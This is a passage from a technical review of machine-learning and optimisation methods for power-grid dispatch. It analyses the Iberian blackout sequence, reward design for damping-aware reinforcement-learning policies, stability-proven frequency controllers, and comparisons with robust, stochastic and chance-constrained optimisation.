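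An oscillation at 0.63 Hz began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. A slower one at 0.2 Hz, in which Iberia swung against eastern Europe, followed at 12:19. Following a protocol agreed between the Spanish and French companies, the operators cut exports to France, reconnected about ten lines in Spain and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France. They also disconnected shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because voltages were low during the oscillations. The oscillations died away, and Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that the damping rose from near zero to about 6 per cent for the faster mode and 4 per cent for the slower one.

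Reconnecting lines and cutting exports also raised the voltage, because both reduced the load on each line. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current. For example, a 400 kV line with a reactance of 30 ohms might produce 60 MVAr of reactive power. At 1,000 MW it absorbs about 188 MVAr, a net absorption of 128 MVAr. At 300 MW it absorbs only 17 MVAr, so it supplies 43 MVAr to the grid and pushes the voltage up.

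Voltages were still within the operating range after the measures. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) and ENTSO-E describe the events that followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, which removes 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
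| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Spanish rules kept renewable plants at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power, so at a power factor of 0.98, a cut of 500 MW removes about 100 MVAr of absorption, regardless of voltage. Each disconnection removed more absorption, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. When the Granada plants tripped, the transmission voltage was 417.9 kV, below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Some plants' protection responded to the voltage on their own side of the transformer, which can be too high while the transmission voltage is normal. About 42 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was unconnected at 12:32, and staff had to switch the reactors by hand.

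This sequence exposes a weakness in most of the learned policies described so far. Lower line loading was one of the causes in ENTSO-E's analysis, but a reward based on line loadings would have treated the reconnections and the export cut as improvements. A simulator with linear power flow does not model voltage, so a policy trained in it could not learn that the same actions are dangerous at some operating points. The usual alarms did not help either. According to the extract of the panel's findings in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), none of the oscillations counted as a violation on Europe's incident scale, and the voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, when the scale requires more than 30.

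Experts disagree about how well the measures worked. EPRI, a US research institute, estimated in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that damping was close to zero during the oscillations, and took this as a sign that the mitigation plan was relatively ineffective. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. The estimate is weak evidence, since a sustained oscillation looks undamped until it stops, and a faulty plant that keeps driving one makes the damping seem lower than it is. For the same reason, part of the recovery that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues measured at 0.63 Hz may reflect the end of the fault. EPRI has stronger support for its points that the oscillations returned after the operators had dealt with them and that fast-starting hydro plants might have helped. It also notes that the conflict works in reverse, because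 generators that absorb reactive power to hold the voltage down provide less damping.

Operators could screen actions for this danger before taking them. For each candidate event, such as a line switching or a plant trip, Albustami and Taha calculate the voltage at every overvoltage relay over the few seconds in which the relay might act. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus grid that reproduces the Iberian mechanism, their method flagged every event that caused a further trip within that time. It solves sparse linear equations instead of running a full simulation for each event, so a runtime filter could plausibly use it to check the actions a policy proposes. It needs the plants' relay settings, and where these are missing it can only report that the result is inconclusive.

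### Rewarding a policy for damping

Papadopoulos and colleagues cite the blackout as a reason to train policies on stability as well as line limits. Their nine-bus grid has three generators and three loads, and one generator covers any imbalance. At each step, the policy can do nothing, switch one line, or adjust one of the other two generators, changing either its output by up to 50 MW or its voltage setting by up to 5 per cent of nominal. After each action, the simulator recomputes the damping ratio of the least-damped mode, and the reward is the sum of the following terms.

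| Item | Points per step |
|---|---|
| The power-flow calculation finds a solution | +1 |
| Each percentage point of damping | +0.2 |
| Each line or transformer overloaded now | −25 |
| Each overload that a single line outage would cause | −0.5 |
| Each megawatt of redispatch | −0.02 |
| Each change of a voltage setting by 1 per cent of nominal | −0.2 |
| Each megawatt by which the balancing generator exceeds its limits | −0.5 |
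| The power-flow calculation finds no solution | −10,000, and the episode ends |

An N-1 overload lowers the reward by 0.5 points, as much as 2.5 percentage points of damping add. If an action raised the damping from 8 to 11 per cent but exposed the grid to an overload after one line outage, the policy would gain 0.1 points per step, before any deduction for the action itself. As with the fixed penalties in the two-line grid, a large enough gain elsewhere can therefore outweigh a loss of N-1 security. Damping alone cannot outweigh a present overload, which subtracts 25 points, because even perfect damping would add only 20.

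The damping term is also linear, so it rewards a given increase equally whether the system is poorly or well damped. For a swing of 4 radians per second, raising the damping from zero to 3 per cent turns an oscillation that never dies out into one that falls to 5 per cent of its size in 25 seconds. Raising it from 12 to 15 per cent only shortens that decay from 6.2 to 4.9 seconds, yet both changes earn 0.6 points. A penalty for damping below a floor would reflect the risk better, and constrained training could treat that floor as a limit.

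The researchers used PPO with impossible actions masked and trained each policy for 500,000 steps, which took about 15 hours. They trained five policies with the damping term and five without it, from different random seeds, and tested all ten on the same 500 unseen load trajectories of 20 steps each. They compared these policies with the idle baseline mentioned earlier, which acts only when there is a present or N-1 overload.

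The policies trained on damping scored average returns of 56.6 to 58.9, against 51.2 to 53.0 for those trained on line limits alone. Much of either score takes no skill, since surviving an episode earns 20 points and a grid with 8 per cent damping earns another 32 over 20 steps. The ranking is unsurprising because the test scored damping for all policies, including those that had never been rewarded for it. The extra damping hardly affected security, which is a more informative result. The largest average penalties for any seed were 0.05 points for present overloads and 0.021 for N-1 overloads. If these are averages per episode, they amount to one present overload and 21 N-1 overloads in 10,000 steps. None of the 50,000 steps with the damping-trained policies had negative damping.

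To test the response to disturbances, Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the episode in which a trained policy reached its highest damping, 15.37 per cent. The idle policy ended the same episode at 7.78 per cent. After the load at one bus jumped by 50 per cent, voltage oscillations died away faster from the trained policy's operating point. The researchers then simulated short circuits at every high-voltage bus, starting from the final operating points of 20 episodes. The critical clearing time is the longest a short circuit can last before generators lose synchronism. In all 20 episodes, the shortest critical clearing time across the buses was longer under the trained policy than under the idle policy. The trained policy's lowest damping in these episodes was 9.63 per cent, above the idle policy's highest of 8.41 per cent.

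The result is consistent, but the baseline is weak. The idle policy does nothing to improve damping, and the researchers chose it over the policies trained on line limits because its damping was lower on average. They did not compare the damping-trained policies with an optimiser or a simple voltage rule. The missing voltage rule matters because only the damping-trained policies changed the generators' voltage settings, which suggests that the gain came from those changes. A rule that set the voltages once at the start might have achieved much of it.

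Raising the voltage is also one of Bialek's three standard ways to damp oscillations, along with connecting more lines and reducing flows between regions. The simulator keeps the two adjustable generators' voltages between 95 and 105 per cent of nominal, but the reward has no term for high voltage elsewhere. The simulated loads also draw more power as voltage rises, which counteracts the rise, and all the generators are conventional rotating machines. Training under these conditions therefore gives a policy no incentive to avoid the Iberian sequence.

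### Frequency controllers with a stability proof

Dispatch also determines how fast the frequency falls after a plant fails, because only the rotating machines that are running store kinetic energy. Just after a loss of $\Delta P$ megawatts, the frequency changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f_0$ is the nominal frequency and $E$ the stored energy in megawatt-seconds. On a 50 Hz grid with 100,000 MW·s, losing 1,000 MW lowers the frequency by 0.25 Hz per second. If wind and solar plants replace half of the rotating machines, the rate doubles. (Bialek considers Spain's stored energy more than adequate on the day of the blackout.) Batteries and wind turbines can compensate within a fraction of a second, since their power electronics can follow almost any response curve, and researchers have trained neural networks to supply that curve.

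A bad curve can make the grid unstable. To rule this out, researchers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the resting point, positive around it and never increases as the system moves. It works like the energy of a ball rolling in a valley with friction. Suppose one generator feeds a large grid over lines without losses, and a battery beside it absorbs a power $u$ that depends only on the frequency deviation $\nu$. With $\delta$ as the angle between the generator and the grid,

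$$\dot\delta=\nu,\qquad M\dot\nu=P_m-P_{\max}\sin\delta-D\nu-u(\nu)$$

where $M$ is the generator's inertia, $P_m$ its mechanical power, $D$ its natural damping and $P_{\max}$ the most power the lines can transfer. Let $\delta_0$ be the resting angle and take

$$V=\tfrac12 M\nu^2+\int_{\delta_0}^{\delta}\left(P_{\max}\sin s-P_m\right)ds$$

Differentiating and substituting the equations of motion cancels every term except two:

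$$\dot V=-D\nu^2-\nu\,u(\nu)$$

If $u$ always has the same sign as $\nu$, then $V$ never rises, and the generator settles from any starting point inside the valley. The proof needs nothing else from the controller, so this condition can be built into the network's structure. For example, let $u(\nu)=\sum_i a_i\tanh(b_i\nu)$, with each $a_i$ and $b_i$ parameterized so that it can't be negative. Reinforcement learning may then choose any such values that lower the cost, and the system is stable before, during and after training.

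*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) is an early work on learned controllers of this kind with stability guarantees. However, real lines lose power as heat, and there is no known formula for the Lyapunov function $V$ in networks with losses. In *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021), Cui and Zhang therefore trained a second neural network to serve as $V$ and penalised the controller for actions that violated the Lyapunov conditions. The controller was stable in their case study, but a penalty on sampled states is weaker than a restriction on the controller's shape because it can miss violations between samples.

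Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a more recent method in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*. They use a neural network to control wind turbines that support diesel generators on a small grid. The network learns by imitation instead of reinforcement, copying solutions that an optimiser computes offline for many sample disturbances. The training program also searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function $V=x^{\top}Px$ and accepts only network weights for which $V$ falls at every step.

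The proof for a neural network uses the fact that its non-linear parts lie within known bounds. For instance, $\tanh(x)$ always lies between 0 and $x$. Suppose a deviation $x$ follows $x_{k+1}=x_k-g\tanh(x_k)$. Then $\tanh(x_k)=s\,x_k$ for some $s$ between 0 and 1, so $x_{k+1}=(1-gs)\,x_k$. If $g$ is between 0 and 2, the square of the deviation falls whatever the value of $s$. For a full network, the same reasoning gives a single matrix condition on all the weights, and the program alternates between improving the imitation and restoring the condition.

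An experiment with a simpler linear controller shows why accurate imitation isn't enough. The controller trained only to copy the optimiser kept the frequency above the limit during the first dip but then began to diverge, whereas it settled when the stability condition was included. Kamal and colleagues tested the neural version in a detailed simulation with two 2 MW diesel generators and three wind turbines. When demand exceeded supply by 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the limit, with it.

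The proof applies to a linear model of one generator and one turbine, whereas the simulated grid is non-linear and has several of each. It also covers only settling, not the depth of the dip. In tests on the linear model, small imitation errors caused some trajectories to fall slightly below the frequency limit, so the researchers suggest training with a stricter limit.

### Why the proofs do not extend to dispatch

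A frequency controller measures the deviation many times during each swing, but an oscillation at 4 radians per second completes about 190 swings between the decisions of a dispatch policy that acts every five minutes. In the example with $\tanh$, if $g$ is a gain multiplied by the time between decisions, a controller that acts every 0.1 seconds may use any gain below 20, while one that acts every five minutes is limited to gains below 0.0067. Dispatch therefore can't damp a swing by reacting to it and can only choose an operating point from which the grid damps the swing by itself.

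The proofs also assume a fixed resting point, while every dispatch moves it. In the one-generator example, the valley has a depth of

$$V_{\max}=2P_{\max}\cos\delta_0-P_m\,(\pi-2\delta_0)$$

and a disturbance that adds more energy than this can carry the generator out of it. At half of the maximum transfer the depth is 0.68 times $P_{\max}$, and at 80 per cent it is 0.17 times. The controller is the same in both cases and its proof holds in both, but the higher transfer leaves only a quarter of the room. If two identical lines carry the power and one fails, $P_{\max}$ halves. A generator running at half of the original maximum then has no valley left and loses synchronism at the smallest push, even if the surviving line is far below its thermal limit.

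Dispatch has no equilibrium either, because net load keeps changing. Its constraints on line outages, ramping and stored energy affect whether a safe action will exist later. A runtime filter needs this property, called recursive feasibility, and a decreasing energy function for one generator doesn't establish it. Fast controllers also depend on dispatch for their power. If a dispatch policy has drained the battery, $u$ is zero whenever the frequency is low. The stability proof still holds, because a response of zero never pushes the frequency the wrong way, but the frequency falls further than it would with a charged battery.

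The practical substitute in dispatch is to test each proposed operating point for damping and for its response to faults. The California grid operator already runs such studies periodically on models of the whole western grid. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues analysed two of these models, with 29,680 buses, from the afternoon and evening of 2 April 2026. The damping of the main north–south mode was 8.6 per cent at 5 pm and 7.6 per cent at 10 pm, when California was importing far more power. Losing two major lines lowered these figures by 1.4 and 1.2 percentage points.

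Computing time limits the use of stability evaluations in both training and operation. The training method of Papadopoulos and colleagues needs half a million evaluations, and each training step takes about 0.1 seconds on a nine-bus grid. At one minute per evaluation on a large grid, training would take almost a year on a single machine. EPRI reports that control rooms typically run their stability tools every five or ten minutes, and that rapid switching can change the grid faster than these tools can assess it. On the morning of the blackout, Spanish operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. A policy that switches lines at every five-minute step could also change the grid again before the previous check had finished.

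## Comparison with optimisation-based dispatch

Damping and voltage checks take computing time whether a learned policy or the operator's software proposes the dispatch. A policy therefore has to do something better than the software can in the same five minutes. Many of the studies described so far did not test this, because they left out the optimisation methods developed for uncertain wind and demand.

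### How optimisation allows for forecast errors

| Method | What it guarantees | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast plus reserves | Enough spare capacity in total for errors up to a chosen size | The spare capacity can reach the place that needs it |
| Rolling-horizon dispatch | The lowest cost over the next few intervals | The forecast is right |
| Stochastic dispatch | The lowest average cost over a set of scenarios | The scenarios and their probabilities describe the future |
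| Chance-constrained dispatch | Each limit holds with a chosen probability | The distribution of errors is known, at least roughly |
| Robust dispatch | The limits hold for every deviation in a chosen set | Real deviations stay inside the set |

*Adaptive Robust Optimization with Dynamic Uncertainty Sets for Multi-Period Economic Dispatch* (Lorca and Sun, 2014) describes the usual practice, in which the dispatch program treats the forecast as certain and separate rules make some plants keep capacity free as reserves. *Ramping Procurement and Bid-Cost Recovery in Real-Time Market* (2026) sizes this capacity to cover 95 per cent of forecast errors. Even if that estimate is right, about 14 of a day's 288 five-minute intervals fall outside the range. Reserves hardly slow the solver, because they add only a few constraints per plant, but the capacity has to be where the grid can deliver it. In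 the two-line grid with 50 MW of wind, A already delivers its secure maximum of 100 MW, so holding 50 MW of reserve there would satisfy a system-wide requirement but be useless when the wind dropped.

Rolling-horizon dispatch, also known as look-ahead dispatch or model predictive control, plans several intervals together. In *Lost Opportunity Costs Under Ramp Stress* (2026), the program solves

$$\min_{p,\,s}\ \sum_{\tau=0}^{H}\Bigl(\sum_g c_g\,p_{g,t+\tau}+v\,s_{t+\tau}\Bigr)$$

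subject to power balance, output limits and ramp limits in every interval, where $s$ is unserved demand and $v$ its price. A version for a real network adds the line and outage limits. The operator carries out only the first interval, then solves again with new data.

Suppose the forecast for the two-line grid shows the wind falling from 50 to 25 and then to 0 MW. A three-interval plan runs B at 10 MW now and 30 MW next, so that it can reach 50 MW in the third interval. This adds about 50 dollars in total, whereas always keeping B at 10 MW as a precaution costs 400 dollars an hour. If the forecast doesn't show the drop, the plan leaves B at zero and the same shortage occurs as before.

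*On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (2025) gives computing time and unreliable forecasts as reasons why operators keep the window short. Like a short training episode, a short window favours plans that sell all their stored energy before the end. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* corrects this by subtracting an estimated value of the remaining energy from the cost.

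The same work also makes the dispatch stochastic by replacing the single forecast with a tree of scenarios. Each node of the tree covers a few days and has a probability, and the program minimises the expected cost. In the earlier example, leaving B at zero costs 10,000 dollars if the wind drops, and running it at 10 MW costs 400 dollars an hour. Stochastic dispatch therefore runs B at 10 MW when the chance of a drop exceeds 4 per cent an hour. A policy trained on the same scenarios should learn the same threshold, but the operator can change the probability in the stochastic program without retraining.

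The difficulty is the size of the tree, since one that splits three ways at each of six points has 1,093 nodes, and each node is a dispatch problem. The multi-day study models only the exchange between large market zones and leaves out ramp limits and unit commitment, the decision about which plants to start and stop. Its results therefore do not account for N-1 security.

A chance constraint reserves a margin on each line. If flow errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$, the flow on line $\ell$ stays within its limit with probability $1-\epsilon$ when

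$$\bar F_\ell + z_{1-\epsilon}\,\sigma_\ell \le r_\ell$$

where $\bar F_\ell$ is the forecast flow and $z_{1-\epsilon}$ is 1.645 for a 5 per cent risk. Suppose A covers wind errors with a standard deviation of 5 MW. A's planned output then has to stay below 91.8 MW, at a cost of 329 dollars an hour. The allowance applies to each interval separately, so unlike the violation budget in constrained reinforcement learning, nobody can save it up for the hours when insecurity pays best. The assumption about errors matters a great deal, though. If the true standard deviation is 8 MW, the risk is 15 per cent instead of 5.

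*A Robust Approach to Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Renewable Generation* (2015) addresses this weakness by letting the distribution's parameters vary within a set, and demonstrates the method on a modified Bonneville Power Administration network with 2,209 buses. *Wasserstein Two-Sided Chance Constraints with An Application to Optimal Power Flow* (2022) protects against all distributions close to the observed errors. With ten renewable plants, its method took 6.9 seconds on a 2,383-bus network and 8.2 seconds on a 3,120-bus network. *Chance Constraints for Improving the Security of AC Optimal Power Flow* (Lubin, Dvorkin and Roald, 2018) applies chance constraints to the nonlinear power-flow equations. Its method needs several modelling assumptions, but the extra computing time was of the same order as one ordinary solve.

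Robust dispatch protects against the worst case in a set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\min_{x}\ \Bigl(c(x)+\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\ \min_{y}\ c(y)\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the dispatch now and $y$ is the later dispatch, which responds to the deviations $d$. Lorca and Sun start from a set that limits each deviation and also their total. In the adversarial-training example, each of the 37 loads could be wrong by up to 3 MW. The tightest natural version of this rule limits their total error to √37 × 3, or about 18 MW, instead of 111 MW. Lorca and Sun then model the wind speed in each interval as depending on earlier speeds and on those at nearby farms. In simulations with real wind data, their dispatch cost less and was more reliable than both look-ahead dispatch and earlier robust models.

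The guarantee assumes that the later dispatch $y$ can be chosen with knowledge of the whole future path of the wind, which no operator has. A schedule can therefore satisfy the guarantee even if a battery has to be full for one path and empty for another, although nobody could prepare for both. *Locational Marginal Pricing for Adaptive Robust Look-Ahead Dispatch with Casual Affine Recourse* (2026) avoids this problem by restricting later outputs to linear functions of deviations that have already happened. Robust dispatch also takes longer to solve than the linear problem, since the software has to search for the worst deviation, but Lorca and Sun describe such models as usually tractable for large systems.

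### Baselines and fair comparisons

A learned policy can look good because the baseline is weak. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared theirs with a mostly idle agent, and Pan and colleagues used a merit-order rule that ignores line limits. In the storage test by Hu and colleagues, the trained policies no longer outlasted a simple rule once the rule also corrected for the state of charge.

For a fair comparison, all the controllers need the same forecasts and the same limits, including the outage limits. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection* (2026) gives its predictive controllers the same price forecast as its PPO policy and fixes the settings of its simple rule before the test.

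Cost comparisons between dispatch methods have to count security violations as a cost. Suppose a policy runs A at 102.5 MW in the two-line grid without wind, which is 2.5 MW above the secure limit. It spends 4,900 dollars an hour, while the secure optimum costs 5,000, and the whole 2 per cent saving comes from the violation. The simplest remedy is to project every proposed dispatch onto the secure set before comparing costs. The comparison also has to put a price on energy left in storage.

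The solver also needs tuning. In Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's study of a 500-bus network, the solver took about 173 seconds with the full list of outage constraints, more than half of a dispatch cycle. With only the six constraints that had been binding in the training data, it took 2.22 milliseconds and violated no constraints in 3,000 test cases. A learned method that takes a few milliseconds is therefore tens of thousands of times faster than the solver with the full list, but no faster than the solver with six constraints.

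### Speed, with and without a convex problem

The linear dispatch problem is a linear or convex quadratic programme, so solvers can find its true optimum efficiently. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, note that its constraints are built into the tools operators use for security-constrained dispatch and unit commitment. Once the solver loads only the constraints that affect the solution, speed is not a reason to replace it with a learned policy.

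Small changes to the question can remove this advantage. Chevalier and Wheeler looked for the smallest change in demand that leaves no feasible dispatch, which would be useful for a filter to check before accepting an action. This problem isn't convex. On a grid of only 14 buses, a leading commercial solver had found the right answer after an hour but still couldn't rule out that an arbitrarily small change in demand would make dispatch infeasible.

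Unit commitment with the full alternating-current (AC) equations is harder still, because it combines yes-or-no decisions with nonlinear physics. According to *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (2025), operators may have to update commitments every few minutes, and they usually rely on a linear approximation to make the problem manageable. A series of US government competitions has sought better methods. The third, documented by Holzer, Elbert and colleagues (2024) in *GO Competition Challenge 3*, covered commitment over several periods, the nonlinear equations and line switching. *Managing power balance and reserve feasibility in the AC unit commitment problem* (2024) reports that solutions to the AC problem have not been widely demonstrated on industry-scale networks within practical time limits. *Evaluating a GPU-Enabled Solver for Scalable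 Unit Commitment in Large Power Grids* (2026) still describes the problem as a substantial computational challenge.

Learning could help here because no method delivers a proven optimum in time. It should therefore be compared with the best approximate solver given the same time limit. The cost savings may be modest, because the 2024 work cites an estimate that correcting the linear solution afterwards gives a dispatch about 1 per cent more expensive than solving the full problem.

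### The 300-bus test

*Loop-OPF* (Chehade and Zhu, November 2026) directly tests N-1 security on the IEEE 300-bus network, which has 69 generators and 411 branches. A single dispatch had to respect the line limits in normal operation and after each of 32 line outages. The paper compares three designs, none of which uses reinforcement learning: a network that learned to copy a solver's answers, a network that learned from the cost and constraints without those answers, and Loop-OPF, which runs the steps of a solver.

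| Design | Secure samples out of 2,000 | Cost above the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks that output the dispatch directly | 1.4% and 15.7% | at least 0.39% after repair |
| Loop-OPF | 100% without repair | less than 0.000001% |

The test used a very strict tolerance, counting a dispatch as secure only if it met every limit to within 0.001 MW. But the two networks' worst overloads after an outage were far larger than this, averaging 18.4 and 12.7 MW. A repair step made every dispatch secure, and the remaining cost gap would be at least $3,900 an hour on a grid with costs of $1 million an hour.

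Loop-OPF repeats one calculation many times. It keeps a price $\nu$ for every line limit and raises the price while the flow is too high:

$$\nu \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \nu+\sigma\,(Hp-g)\bigr)$$

where $Hp-g$ is the amount by which each flow exceeds its limit and $\sigma$ is a step size. Each plant then adjusts its output to its own cost and these prices, and the cycle repeats. This is nearly the multiplier update of constrained reinforcement learning. The difference is that Loop-OPF finds the prices afresh for the present demand, whereas a trained policy has to work with whatever the multiplier taught it. In the two-line grid without wind, the price on A's limit would settle at 40 dollars.

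Loop-OPF is better understood as a lightly tuned solver than as a learned policy, because training sets only its step sizes, which come down to two numbers per network in these tests. Chehade and Zhu prove that its result is optimal if the iterations converge, regardless of training. Training roughly halves the number of iterations, from about 4,096 to 2,048 on the 300-bus grid without outage limits. At 1.55 to 1.95 milliseconds each, 2,048 iterations take three to four seconds, and outage limits would add to that time.

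The test covers only the 32 lines with the largest flows, and Chehade and Zhu adapted the two competing networks themselves. They also didn't time Loop-OPF against a solver that loads only the important constraints. The result is still relevant to reinforcement learning because most learned dispatch policies also turn a state into an output in one pass, with nothing in the network to keep that output within the limits.

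### Letting a model choose the constraints

A hybrid can instead use a trained model to predict which limits will matter and a solver to compute the dispatch with only those limits. The guarantee still holds if the program then calculates every flow after every outage, adds any limits the dispatch breaks, and solves again until the dispatch breaks none. Leaving out limits cannot raise the minimum cost, so a solution to the reduced problem that respects all the limits is also the cheapest solution to the full problem.

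Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi examined when it is worth predicting which constraints will bind. They compared a predictor with a fixed list of all constraints that had ever been binding. Listing a constraint that turns out not to matter changes neither the dispatch nor its cost, so the predictor can save time but can't find a cheaper dispatch. On the 500-bus network, it saved 0.07 milliseconds per dispatch. Before the final check, its answers broke a limit in 4.6 per cent of cases. On the 118-bus network, the time saved would equal the time spent on training after about 100 million decisions, or 950 years at one decision every five minutes.

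A fixed list of constraints can fail when the network changes. In the study's data, maintenance and faults put the 118-bus network into 221 configurations, which together needed 57 constraints, compared with about eight for any single configuration. Even a list of every constraint seen in one group of configurations missed at least one needed constraint in 16.9 per cent of new configurations. The problem almost disappeared at 2,000 buses, and the check for broken limits detects any violations that a missing constraint causes.

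Unit commitment is different because an unnecessary plant costs money. If generator B costs 300 dollars an hour just to stay running, a fixed schedule that always includes it wastes that amount whenever the wind makes B superfluous. In the tests by Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, fixed commitments cost 4 to 12 per cent more than the optimum. Their alternative has three steps:

1. A neural network predicts which plants should run in each hour.
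2. A repair step starts the cheapest additional plants wherever the prediction can't serve demand securely.
3. A linear dispatch program sets the outputs.

| Network | Cost above the solver's answer | Time per day planned | Solver's time | Test days served securely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 2.9% | 0.06 s | 9.6 s | 43 of 43 |
| 500 buses | 0.2% | 1.07 s | 17.3 s | 30 of 30 |

Without the repair step, the network's prediction failed on 95 per cent of days at 118 buses and on every day at 500. The comparison slightly favours learning because the solver stopped once it was within 5 per cent of the optimum. Also, 17 seconds is already short for planning a day. A much simpler method, which tries the commitments of similar past days and keeps the cheapest that works, came within 0.23 per cent at 118 buses but found no workable plan on three of the 43 days.

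A predictor can also help more in the nonlinear version of preventive dispatch. *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (Alizadeh, Zeynali and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts the relevant pairs of outage and limit from the state of the grid. The method drops an outage if another one violates all the same limits more severely. On networks of 60 and 118 buses, it cut computing time substantially and hardly changed the dispatch. However, it deliberately tolerates small violations after an outage. An operator bound by a strict N-1 rule would have to set that tolerance to zero and lose some of the time saved.

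### Better use of uncertain information

Comparisons with predictive control show that access to forecasts matters more than the kind of controller. Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, studied a commercial building in Portugal with solar panels, a 200 kWh battery and time-of-day electricity prices. One controller planned each day once, assuming that the previous day's demand and sunshine would repeat. Over 2023, it achieved 99.2 per cent of the saving possible with perfect knowledge of each day. Under a SAC policy, the building paid 1,284 euros more than it would have without a battery, partly because the policy charged and discharged the battery needlessly.

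The policy was at a disadvantage because it received the current demand, sunshine and price but no forecast, and the researchers did little tuning. However, it trained on about 14 passes through the same year they used to test it, which should have helped. The problem is also easy for a planner, because the prices follow a fixed timetable and no network limits apply.

The amounts in euros can't all be right. The stated saving implies a bill of about 31,400 euros without the battery, but buying the building's entire 143.8 MWh at the highest price would cost only 28,760 euros. A factor of four, the number of quarter-hours in an hour, could explain the mismatch. The ranking of the controllers is probably still correct, because they all share the same data and cost formula.

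Learning did better on a hydrogen plant in *Towards Sustainable Hydrogen Systems* (2026), where a policy with short-term forecasts earned nearly as much profit as predictive control. It also ran the plant more smoothly and with more foresight than a policy without forecasts. Coming close to predictive control is an achievement, but it doesn't support the claim that a learned policy makes better use of the same information.

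Learning could help a planner account for rewards beyond its planning window. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026) tests controllers for a battery at a wind farm that pays penalties when it delivers less than scheduled, with forecasts reaching only one to three steps ahead. All the controllers face the same wind, limits and forecast errors. Replanning at every step is not enough if the controller gives leftover energy no value, so the proposed method adds a value function, which estimates the later reward from each state. For grid dispatch, this suggests using reinforcement learning to estimate the value of the energy left at the end of a rolling-horizon plan, and leaving the line limits to the solver.

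### Doing without a model

Model-free training still needs a simulator, which solves the same power-flow equations an optimiser would use. An optimiser takes the network model as input at each decision, so a changed rating or a lost line only requires new data, whereas a trained policy's weights encode the network as it was during training.

Chehade and Zhu tested two networks that receive the post-outage grid as an input. On outages absent from training, the networks' worst overloads averaged between 2.5 and 17.6 per cent of the line's rating on the three congested test grids. Loop-OPF stayed at or below 1.6 per cent. Giving a network the correct grid therefore didn't ensure that it used that input correctly.

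The argument is stronger for quantities that no one can write equations for, such as how customers respond to a price. But optimisation-based methods can also learn these from data. Lorca and Sun fit their wind model to past records, and the battery controller in Portugal needed only the previous day's measurements.

### Switching choices

Exact optimisation struggles most with switching, so the natural competitor to reinforcement learning there is a simple search. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) compares a rule-based agent with a PPO agent on a 36-substation competition grid that suffers random line failures. Both agents chose from the same 508 of the grid's 66,918 possible substation actions. A search had selected 300 of the 508 because they keep line loadings low even after a further line failure. The rule-based agent acts only when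 a line loading exceeds 0.9. It then simulates actions from this set and takes the one with the lowest resulting peak loading.

| Agent | Average score over 30 runs of the test set |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 (by definition) |
| Rule-based, original 208 actions | 38.4 |
| Rule-based, with the 300 extra actions | 41.9 |
| Rule-based, also returning to the reference configuration | 48.9 |
| PPO, with the same actions and reversals | 49.1 |

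Better rules raised the score by 10.5 points, and replacing them with a trained policy added 0.2, a difference well within chance. PPO also started from a network trained to imitate the rule-based agent, so its score doesn't show what reinforcement learning finds unaided. PPO was clearly faster, because it ranks the actions in one pass and simulates them only until it finds a suitable one. Both agents scored far below the 80 points given for completing every scenario.

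Fuxjäger and colleagues report a clearer gain from an earlier version of their controller, which won the 2022 competition. A learned switching agent combined with a redispatch optimiser survived 82 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the optimiser alone, and cut redispatch costs by 60 per cent. The optimiser alone is a sound baseline for measuring the value of switching, but measuring the value of learning would require a comparison with the same optimiser plus a rule-based switching search. The results of Krame Kadurha and colleagues, whose controller has no learned policy, suggest that this combination would be a strong competitor.

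Switching plans also depend on the forecast. When Fuxjäger and colleagues changed wind output by 10 per cent, or moved a quarter of it between the east and west of the grid, more than three quarters of the planned actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made overloads much worse. A redispatch optimiser could correct some of these overloads in the next interval if the plants still had room to ramp.

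## What tests and proofs show about a trained policy

An average hides the rare actions that make overloads much worse, as a few planned switching actions did when wind output changed. An operator needs to know how often such actions occur and how much worse they can make an overload, and the usual kinds of evidence differ widely in how well they show this.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
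|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | A ranking of policies on the same scenarios | How often and how badly each policy breaks a limit |
| Violation rate | How often limits break in the scenarios tested | Violations too rare to appear in the test |
| Survival rate | The grid avoids collapse for the length of the test | N-1 security, and reserves that run down slowly |
| Stress test | The response to one chosen change | Other changes, and how likely any of them is |
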